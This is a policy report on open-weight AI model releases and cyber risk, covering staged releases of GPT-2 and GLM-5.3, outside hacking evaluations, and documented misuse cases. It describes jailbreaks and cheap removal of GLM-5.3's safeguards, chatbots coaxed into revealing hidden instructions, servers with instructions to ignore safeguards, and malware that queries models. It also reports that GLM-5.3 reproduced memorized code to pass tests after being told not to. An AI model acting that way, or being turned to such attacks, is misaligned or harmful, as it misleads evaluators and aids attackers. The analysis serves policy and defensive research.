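Test scores also don't measure changes in cost and privacy. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but can run on two Apple desktop computers, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises it as the first model in its class to do so. If such a model were no better at hacking than one that needs a rented server, a developer that compared only their scores would find no marginal risk, even though the model would let more people make attempts that no company can see.

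### What other developers promise and publish

Meta's rules resemble OpenAI's. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI. It sorts models into critical, high, and moderate or lower risk. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, a model is high risk when its abilities could substantially contribute to a scenario that leads to catastrophe.

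Meta usually tests a model before adding safeguards, then assesses how much risk remains with them in place. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) applies the same standards to open and closed releases. These standards can still lead to different results, because filters and monitoring reduce the remaining risk of a closed model, while the risk of an open release is close to what Meta measured before adding safeguards. Meta's framework partly allows for this, because the company promises to update its report when it makes a closed model open.

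Meta's practice has varied. It released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without publishing an assessment of the model against its own framework, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. The first Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed, and Meta judged in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that the model's risk was acceptable for use within the company's own AI service. In August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, according to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026).

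Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results in the model card but promised the full evaluation report for later, so anyone could download the weights before the report was available. Meta did not say in the announcement whether it had retrained the model as an attacker would. Outsiders can infer little from the extra safety training about how the model would behave after such retraining, since an attacker would be trying to remove that training's effects.

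In September, Meta had not yet decided whether to release the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Holding back the newest model while publishing the previous one is a crude form of caution, but it also protects a company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more.

The leading Chinese developers have published less about their decisions. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. The companies may have run tests that they didn't publish. By mid-2025, France's Mistral had published rules for screening users' requests, but no tests of dangerous abilities.

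Outside testers can fill some of this gap, as the British and American institutes did with K3. But unless the developer gives them the weights early, they can't try hostile retraining until the model is published, which is too late to affect the decision to release it.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want to replace these private judgements with shared standards. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that a model is safe enough for the degree of openness it wants. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank, a medical database, gives data only to approved scientists. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated system for running experiments without obtaining the weights.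 Some models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

The government institutes that test AI would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology. The standard could also depend on how well prepared society is. For example, if companies that make DNA to order screened requests more carefully, a model with the same knowledge of biology would do less harm, so a higher threshold might be safe.

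The tier for verified researchers is the most fragile, because a single leak would make the model available to everyone. If 500 people held copies and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing or leaking theirs in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. A sandbox largely avoids this risk, but it takes away much of what researchers want from open weights, including the ability to work on private data without relying on the developer. Özcan and colleagues accept that such systems cost money to run and that some researchers would lose access.

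Some supporters of open weights oppose any restriction on the most capable models. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety and argues that reserving advanced AI for a few institutions is itself dangerous. Tiered access would give somebody the power to decide who counts as a trusted researcher. But Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for sharing useful abilities widely than for sharing help with biological weapons, where one attacker may do great harm no matter how many peaceful users have the same model.

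### If rivals publish anyway

A more practical objection is that one developer's restraint achieves little when others can publish a similar model. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 67%. If one company promises never to publish, the chance falls only to 59%. If all five instead halve their chances, it falls to 41%, so a modest agreement among them would achieve more than one company's complete restraint.

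Özcan and colleagues describe a case like this from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, meanwhile, published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. They concede that this measure does not match Anthropic's tests for weapons risk. R1 may have been much less useful to a weapon-maker, but nobody could be sure without a comparable test.

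The objection is weaker when the developer is ahead of its rivals, because withholding the weights gives defenders time to prepare even if a rival eventually publishes an equally capable model. That time may be shrinking for hacking, but it helps most when the withheld model is far more capable than anything people can download, which is also when releasing it would carry the greatest marginal risk.

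## Staged release: GPT-2 in 2019 and GLM-5.3 in 2026

A developer that is worried about a model but still plans to publish it can release it in stages. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019, when it published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over almost nine months. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

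### Nine months with GPT-2

GPT-2 learned from about eight million web pages to predict how a text continues. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 with samples that stayed coherent for several paragraphs, which was rare for earlier models. OpenAI published only the smallest version and withheld the three larger ones, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the full model to write false news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. OpenAI said it was unsure of the decision and called the staged release an experiment.

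| Number of weights | Published | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | – |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University, one of four research groups that OpenAI gave early access to the full model. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. The other two groups, at the universities of Texas and Oregon, worked on detecting the model's text and measuring its biases. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output,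 a rate the company thought too low to rely on without other evidence.

OpenAI said the Cornell scores made it more inclined to publish the largest model, which scored only 0.19 points above the 774-million-weight version but 0.84 points above the version from May. Comparing each stage only with the one before makes the last step look small. The same happens when different companies release a series of slightly better models.

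Between stages, OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing the idea but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out, and conceded that it could not know of every threat. The clearest demonstration came in October 2019, before OpenAI published the largest model, when Harvard student Max Weiss used an adapted GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments to a US government consultation on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. His comments made up more than half of the total. He then told the officials and withdrew them.

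Many researchers thought the delay was unjustified. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making the work hard to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his response *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. If the danger was exaggerated, OpenAI had mostly gained publicity and kept other scientists from checking its results.

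OpenAI also lost control over when a model like the full GPT-2 became available. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Anyone could download it more than ten weeks before OpenAI released the original.

No obvious wave of misuse followed the full release in November, probably more because GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals than because of the delay. It often wandered off the subject, and a spammer who needs one convincing message can write it himself and send it a million times. The nine-month delay did allow research on detection and propaganda that outsiders could hardly have done without access to the larger models.

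### What Z.ai announced

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It planned to finish its security assessments, strengthen the safeguards and publish the weights in about two weeks. It had published the weights of GLM-5.2 only three days after opening that model to subscribers. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

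GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to Z.ai's model card, and starts from the same base model as GLM-5.2. It improved on GLM-5.2 entirely through further training, in which it practised long tasks in simulated workspaces and was rewarded for completing them. Some of these tasks involved finding security flaws, but Z.ai writes in the model card that hacking ability still "developed faster than we expected". If Z.ai could not predict this, it could hardly have decided on the precautions before training the model.

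| Z.ai's reported results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws and proving they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: writing exploits for Chrome | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed out of 869, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: the same tasks, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 |

The model card lists Anthropic's scores under Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers block exploit writing, so the exploit scores more likely belong to Mythos 5. Z.ai calculated the time limits on ExploitGym partly from each model's usual speed instead of timing every attempt.

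GLM-5.3's score for finding flaws rose by less than a tenth, but its ExploitBench score more than doubled and its ExploitGym results more than tripled. Attackers need a working exploit, while defenders mainly need to find flaws, although an exploit can help them prove that a flaw is serious. The new training therefore probably improved the model more for attackers than for defenders, even though Z.ai presented it as a tool for defence.

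Z.ai had already used its models to look for flaws in real software. It reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some about 40 years old. The projects included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. Z.ai also started a programme, Open Source Shield, to check selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to its models.

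### The safeguards and the licence

Z.ai added classifiers to its own service to screen requests, and software to monitor the model's reasoning and actions. It also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only the refusal training, and can remove it instead of applying for the verified users' version.

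A month earlier, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that this does not stop people who run it privately. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 after release.

It is also unclear how far Z.ai limited access during the two weeks. Z.ai announced that selected security partners would evaluate the model first, in controlled settings. But Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote the same day, in *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier*, that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use it. Those subscriptions cost $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Ordinary customers may therefore have had access to the model while its weights were still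 private, although Z.ai could still screen their requests and ban users.

The same article, written while Z.ai was still holding back the main model's weights, reports that the company had already published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller related model with about 320 billion parameters. OpenAI also published GPT-2's smaller versions first. Releasing the smaller model first is cautious only if it is much less dangerous, and the main model's card does not include scores for Flash.

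The main weights came out in the last week of August. The Italian technology firm noze, in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), dates them to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline of the 28th. The delay lasted 11 to 14 days. The licence is almost the same as the MIT licence that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, and lets people use, alter, sell and pass on the model. The one added condition is that a company selling access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates took in more than $10 billion over any twelve months.

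Such a review could be useful because it gives Z.ai a say in how the biggest hosts run the model. But only a few giant companies exceed the $10 billion threshold, which is 500 times the revenue limit in Kimi K3's licence, and those companies probably already screen their customers more carefully than small hosts do. The condition does not apply to small hosts, to people who run GLM-5.3 privately, or to Flash, which is under the ordinary MIT licence.

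### What outside testers found

The first government assessment came on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI, the US testing body, found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues published their own tests of GLM-5.3, done for Anthropic, on 29 September. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it competes with Z.ai and sells the closed models that it compared with GLM-5.3.

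*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures showing that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. If the two models were equally good and every attempt were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more over half the time.

The 50 successes are 12% of the attempts. This figure is not directly comparable with Z.ai's score of 54.4%, because Z.ai gave credit for partial progress towards an exploit and combined the model's achievements over three runs at each task, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits, one attempt at a time. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, but that was no longer Anthropic's best model, as Mythos 5 had replaced it in June.

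In Anthropic's second test, the models tried to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. The numbers are small for such a firm conclusion, because a model with a 3% chance of success on each task would fail all 100 about one time in twenty. But the result fits the large improvement on ExploitBench.

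In a less formal but perhaps more worrying trial, an Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI got a similar result against Firefox in October.

In Anthropic's simulated trials, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. Even at 64%, an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average if the attempts are independent, so the safeguards add little to the attacker's costs. Anthropic chose the techniques and could have prepared Claude for them, so the comparison with Claude is less reliable than the result for GLM-5.3 alone. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards entirely at about $1,200.

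Two other groups with no competing model reached broadly similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its tests on 30 October, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once and refused none. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the strongest performance Irregular has recorded from an openly available model.

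To complete those three attacks, GLM-5.3 had to move from one machine to others, recover from failed approaches and repair its own tools. Pogorelec writes that Irregular saw closed models begin to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 had been weakest on long attacks like these, so GLM-5.3 seems to have improved at more than short exercises.

Irregular's other tests give a reason to doubt some of the scores. Testers often take an open-source program, insert a flaw and ask the model to find it. A model that has memorized the original code from its training can spot the change without working out why the new code is unsafe. Irregular examined the successful runs and found that memorized code had contributed to about 80% of them, although in some cases the model had already found the flaw. Even when the testers forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code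 from memory, it repeatedly did so and used that code to reach the right answers.

This trick would not help with an undiscovered flaw in a real program, because the code the model remembers contains the same flaw. Z.ai's CyberGym score could have a related problem, because that test uses known flaws and the model may have seen the repaired code. Z.ai cut off most internet access and removed the projects' change histories, but neither measure erases what a model learned in training. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so GLM-5.3 is not necessarily behind them. The exploits that Anthropic and Epoch AI obtained are better evidence because they had to work.

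### Two weeks or four months

A delay before release gives software developers time to fix the flaws that a model has already found. Two weeks may be too short, since finished Firefox patches took a median of 19 days to reach users in early 2026. Business computers running Windows may not restart until day 11 of an update, so a two-week delay would leave three days to confirm a flaw, write the patch and test it. Security researchers who report a flaw commonly give the developer 90 days before publishing the details.

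If developers repaired half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, about 1,760 of the 2,436 that Z.ai reported would still be open after two weeks and about 150 after four months. The real rate is unknown and surely varies between projects. Z.ai may have reported many of the flaws before its announcement, which would have given developers more time to repair them than the delay alone.

Defenders had Mythos Preview for roughly four months before anyone could download a model that came close to it at writing exploits. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. At that stage Anthropic still controlled the model and could have cut off a partner that misused it.

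That advantage went to the organisations Anthropic chose. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might wait months for access, or never get it. Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should not belong to a few closed providers. Hugging Face had recently provided a good example when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered in July, after US closed models refused to help. Open weights give every defender access immediately, but also give it to attackers on the same day. Giving open-source maintainers a longer period of access before release would have helped more of the people Z.ai said it wanted to protect.

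### Time to test

Two weeks is enough for some useful tests, since the British and American institutes needed only one week to publish preliminary results for Kimi K3. The main outside results for GLM-5.3, however, came after its weights were released. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after release, Anthropic about a month after, and Irregular and Japan's institute about two months after. Z.ai's partners may have given it private warnings during the delay, but the public had little evidence beyond the company's own scores.

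Testing before release matters only if a bad result can change the decision. Z.ai named an approximate release date before it had finished its assessments. In a statement quoted by Lambert, it said that once the evaluations and preparations are complete, "we will publish GLM-5.3's complete model weights". It did not say what result would stop publication. In February 2019, OpenAI set no date for releasing the full GPT-2, and it used what it learned from each stage to decide on the next. It also did not say what result would have made it stop.

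The two companies could also learn different things while they waited. OpenAI had published the weights of weaker models, so it could look for misuse by people whom no provider was monitoring. Z.ai let people use the full model through a service that it monitored, which gives a better idea of what the model can do but a worse one of how people will use it in private. Someone planning a crime has good reason to wait two weeks for the download, so finding little misuse on a monitored service is weak evidence that there will be little after the weights are released.

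### After the weights are out

By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3, 74,544 of one set of compressed copies that need less memory, and 441,348 of Flash. These counts can include the same person several times, but GLM-5.3 had clearly been downloaded too widely to be recalled.

Lambert therefore thinks safeguards like Z.ai's barely matter when the weights are going to be released, and that another developer would publish such a model if Z.ai did not. He wants governments or industry groups to prepare software for such models on a much larger scale than one company can. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably speed up attacks. OpenAI sells a competing closed model, but Anthropic's tests six weeks later supported the technical part of his concern.

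*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* expressed less concern, noting that Kimi K3 had produced no full exploits in the joint British and American tests in July. That was reasonable evidence in August, but it concerned a different model, and GLM-5.3 later produced 50 full exploits in Anthropic's test.

Despite Lambert's argument, a delay can still give defenders time, but how much depends on how far behind the developer's rivals are. A four-month wait gives defenders the full four months if the nearest rival is six months behind, but only about two weeks if the rival is two weeks behind. GPT-2's delay became much less useful when the Brown graduates published their copy, and the head start from Mythos Preview shrank when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A developer rarely knows how close its rivals are, but it can at least use the time by giving outside testers the weights on the first day of the delay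 and waiting for their results before it sets a release date.

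## Open-weight models in real attacks

People had downloaded GLM-5.3 tens of thousands of times by early September 2026, but download counts do not show how they used it. Investigators have documented only a few attacks in which criminals or spies used an open-weight language model. In the best documented ones, the model probably ran on the servers of a company that could have seen the requests. The clearest case of misuse without such a company is still the abuse imagery that offenders make with image generators run on their own computers.

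Evidence that a particular model was used in an attack is strong when investigators recover the attacker's software or conversations, and weak when they have only a seller's claim or the unusual speed of the attack.

### Malware that calls a model

In July 2025, Ukrainian government officials received emails that seemed to come from a ministry colleague. The attachment installed a program that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, named LameHug. The program used a language model to generate commands, then ran them to gather information about the computer and send documents to the attackers. CERT-UA attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Google, which calls the program PromptSteal, said in November 2025 that it had not previously seen malware query a language model in a real operation.

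LameHug's code contained both the model's name and the requests sent to it, so the identification is very reliable. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. But LameHug reached it through Hugging Face's hosted service, so a provider could have seen the requests and cut off access. The attackers seem to have prepared for losing access. The security company SentinelOne counted 284 different access keys in the malware, so cancelling one would have done little to stop it.

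The commands were routine, and a programmer could have written them into the malware, so the model probably added little to what APT28 could already do. Relying on the model also created a weakness, because LameHug could not get its commands if it lost contact with Hugging Face.

PromptLock shows that investigators can correctly identify the model a program uses and still mistake a research prototype for an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, the first ransomware (a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment) to use an AI model. The model was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published three weeks earlier. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The program had no known victims, and ESET thought it looked unfinished. Researchers at New York University then recognised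 it as their own prototype, which they had uploaded while testing it.

The university team estimated that one complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, which would cost about 70 cents at commercial prices for a leading model. A thousand attacks would cost about $700, so an attacker would save very little by avoiding the provider's fee. Avoiding account bans could save much more, because bans added an average of $20 to each attempt in the earlier example.

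### Criminal chatbots

Criminals can also buy access to a model that someone else has set up. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, offered help with fraudulent emails and malware for roughly €60 to €100 a month. Its seller said he had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Buyers had only his word for this, and sellers in this market have a reason to exaggerate.

In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold under the WormGPT name and got them to reveal their hidden instructions. One ran on xAI's Grok, a closed model, and the other apparently on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The hidden instructions are better evidence of the underlying model than an advertisement, though a chatbot can give false information about itself. The Grok version also shows that a criminal product may not use open weights at all, because a seller can offer jailbroken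 access to another company's commercial service.

Buyers of these chatbots have less privacy than they would if they ran a model themselves, because the seller can read their requests, and so can the police if they seize the server. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could now avoid the seller by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it themselves (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). Users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak it.

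Interest on a forum is weak evidence of successful crime. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who had seen the discussions, told Axios in June that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real use were not very good. He thought criminals wanted to use AI at scale but mostly lacked the skill. He said this two months before GLM-5.3 was available to download.

### Unprotected servers

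Many people who run open-weight models leave them open to strangers by accident. Ollama, a popular program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the same computer. If the owner opens it to the internet without adding a password, anyone who finds the address can use the model. In September 2025, Cisco's security researchers found more than 1,100 Ollama servers exposed this way, about a fifth of which had a model ready to use.

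A much larger survey by SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys, published in January 2026, found 175,000 exposed addresses in 130 countries over 293 days. The higher figure does not show growth, because this survey searched for longer and more widely than the first. About 23,000 of the machines accounted for most of the activity. At least 201 of the 175,000, or roughly one in 870, had instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards.

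A criminal can use an exposed server for free, and the requests appear to come from the owner's machine, much as requests made with a stolen key are charged to somebody else's account. The owner may have records of the requests but no reason to look at them. The largest open-weight models would not fit on most of these servers, but small models are enough to write fraudulent messages.

These surveys count opportunities for misuse. Researchers put decoy servers online to find out whether anyone takes those opportunities. Pillar Security reported 35,000 attack sessions against its decoys in December 2025 and January 2026, and found a marketplace that resold access to other people's AI systems. This is good evidence that criminals steal access to models, but much weaker evidence of what their customers do with that access.

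### Attacks run by AI agents in 2026

In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, in over 55 countries. The break-ins took about five weeks. Amazon thought the attacker had limited skill, and he abandoned well-defended targets for easier ones. A researcher who found the attacker's unprotected server reported signs of both DeepSeek and Claude in its files.

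This is strong evidence about the models because it comes from the attacker's working files. It also suggests he saw no need to choose between open and closed models. Amazon described the services as commercial, so he was probably paying a provider for DeepSeek, and that provider could have banned him.

The largest recent campaigns used ARTEX, a program that directs AI agents in penetration tests. An operator names a target and an objective, then one agent plans each step and others carry it out. A Chinese developer published the code in July 2026, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), and traces of it turned up in attacks on South Korean banks in late September. The developer closed the source on 8 October, but more than 12,000 copies already existed and, like published weights, they could not be recalled.

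Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon from China and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea. Another, Storm-0940, is aligned with the Chinese state and used ARTEX to attack ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. ARTEX-linked campaigns also targeted the European Commission and the British internet company 123 Reg, according to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon*.

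The ConnectWise attack led to attempted sign-ins to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, but it gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). In several cases, gaining this access took less than three hours.

The ARTEX campaigns show how quickly attackers adopt published hacking software, but the role of open-weight models in them is unknown. ARTEX is open-source and its developer is Chinese, but neither fact shows that the attacks used an open-weight model, because ARTEX is the software around the model. Investigators can recognise ARTEX from traces on a victim's network without knowing which model planned the attack or whether a provider was running it.

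### Black October

So many serious flaws and break-ins came to light on 21 and 22 October 2026 that people began to speak of "Black October". The worst were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. An attacker could have used them to take over a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Wikipedia and the message board 4chan took some services offline until they could install the patch.

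Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that researchers found the PHP flaws partly with an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI says they did so before attackers. An AI-written French summary of a newsletter, Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and dates the discovery to August. The researchers then kept the flaws secret for about two months while a fix was prepared. The PHP Foundation said Claude Mythos had examined the code earlier, apparently without finding the flaws.

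*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) also lists incidents that did not involve a clever new attack. In one, somebody posted a set of Linux flaws in the wrong group chat. In another, the Indian company eMudhra, which issued certificates that prove a website's identity, had used very weak secret keys, one of which was the number 4. A researcher said Claude broke them with a single request.

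Some of the incidents were real break-ins. Someone published a password-stealing version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, and the hosting company Zeabur decided to close after a breach affecting 321,810 accounts. But Le Fil IA cites a count by the researcher Joshua Achiam in which only about four of sixteen major incidents took place that week. The others were older discoveries that became public at the same time. Le Fil IA also reports that there was no proof of large-scale exploitation at that point.

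Neither Sabin nor Le Fil IA connects any of this with an open-weight model, and the models they name are closed. Black October is therefore mainly evidence that AI has become very good at finding flaws, and defenders found the most serious ones first. Open-weight models may have mattered more afterwards, when the PHP patches were public but many websites had not installed them. GLM-5.3 had exploited a similar delay in the Firefox experiment. It would be hard to tell whether an open-weight model was used to attack an unpatched website, because an exploit can look much the same whether a person, GLM-5.3 or a closed model wrote it.

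### The Binance theft

A week later, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Futurism reported that month that Binance's investigation found the attackers had prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The AI tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new element and that none of the other steps required AI. Hijacking a victim's AI tool differs from running a downloaded model to plan or carry out an attack, and the published findings give no reason to blame an open-weight model.

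Microsoft lists two North Korean groups among the users of ARTEX, so North Korean groups do use AI for hacking. It is therefore plausible that AI helped somewhere in the Binance operation, but the listing does not connect ARTEX with the theft. Investigators can be confident about who carried out an attack without knowing which model, if any, the attackers used.

### Plots and attacks by terrorists

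By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker listed more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI was used for operational help. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The totals combine open-weight and closed models, so the number of cases involving open weights is unknown. They also do not show that AI caused any of the deaths, because some of the attackers might have succeeded without it.

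Terrorists can get help from closed models too. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) says that the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its staff. While this remains true, terrorists have less reason to set up an open-weight model themselves, unless they fear that a closed model's provider will report them.

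Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Juelich in interviews in 2025 and early 2026 that the group had begun using AI years earlier. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of such use will be cumulative rather than sudden, and identifies propaganda and recruitment as among the most important areas. A gradual effect would be hard to see in a list of attacks.

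### The dispute over missing evidence

On 6 October 2026, about six weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert argued that little public harm had followed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more incidents and accelerated existing trends, but without a sudden jump in risk. He wrote that warnings about open-weight models crippling essential systems were testable predictions, and that the evidence so far was against them.

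On 30 October, after Black October and the first news from Binance, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a costly and turbulent change in how companies maintain software, and that some AI safety researchers had described it reasonably. He still objected to the strongest warnings, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in the wrong hands would be "an actual disaster".

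Lambert also pointed out that the exploit in the Firefox experiment was only one step in an attack. This is a good reason to expect less harm than a model's test scores suggest, but a weaker reason to expect no harm, because criminals have been luring people to web pages for decades without AI.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, however, concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledged that its abilities also help defenders. Their claim is about capability and Lambert's is about observed harm, so both could be right.

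Six weeks is also a short test because attacks take time to become public. Anthropic published its account of the 2025 espionage campaign about two months after detecting it. ARTEX first appeared in reported attacks two to three months after its release. If somebody had used GLM-5.3 in an attack two weeks after its release, and the victim had noticed immediately and published two months later, the case would have become public around 10 November, after both of Lambert's articles. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism makes a similar point about prosecutions, which reflect conduct from months or years earlier and leave out cases that never lead to a charge.

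### What investigators can still find

The provider of an open-weight model can't see an attacker running it locally, but the target can still notice the attack. Storm-0940, for example, made about 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to Le Fil IA. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin was therefore only partly right when he told Axios that an attacker running GLM-5.2 locally would have "zero visibility to any provider or defender".

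| Where investigators look | What they may find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's program | The model's name, stored requests and access keys | LameHug |
| A provider's records | Requests, account details and working hours | The 2025 espionage campaign |
| The attacker's own computer or server | The weights, saved conversations and plans | The firewall attacks reported by Amazon |
| The victim's network | The attacker's tools, speed and network addresses | ARTEX |

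Victims usually have some evidence from their own networks, but this evidence reveals the least about the model. A program like LameHug must contain what it needs to reach its model, so anyone who captures the program learns a good deal about the model. But an attacker who uses a model only to prepare an exploit may leave no trace of it on the victim's network. If the attacker ran the model privately, the best evidence is on the machines used to run it, and investigators must first identify the attacker to find them.

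Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models. For example, if attackers used closed and local models equally often, but investigators identified and reported the model in 20% of closed-model attacks and 2% of local-model attacks, there would be ten times as many reports about closed models.

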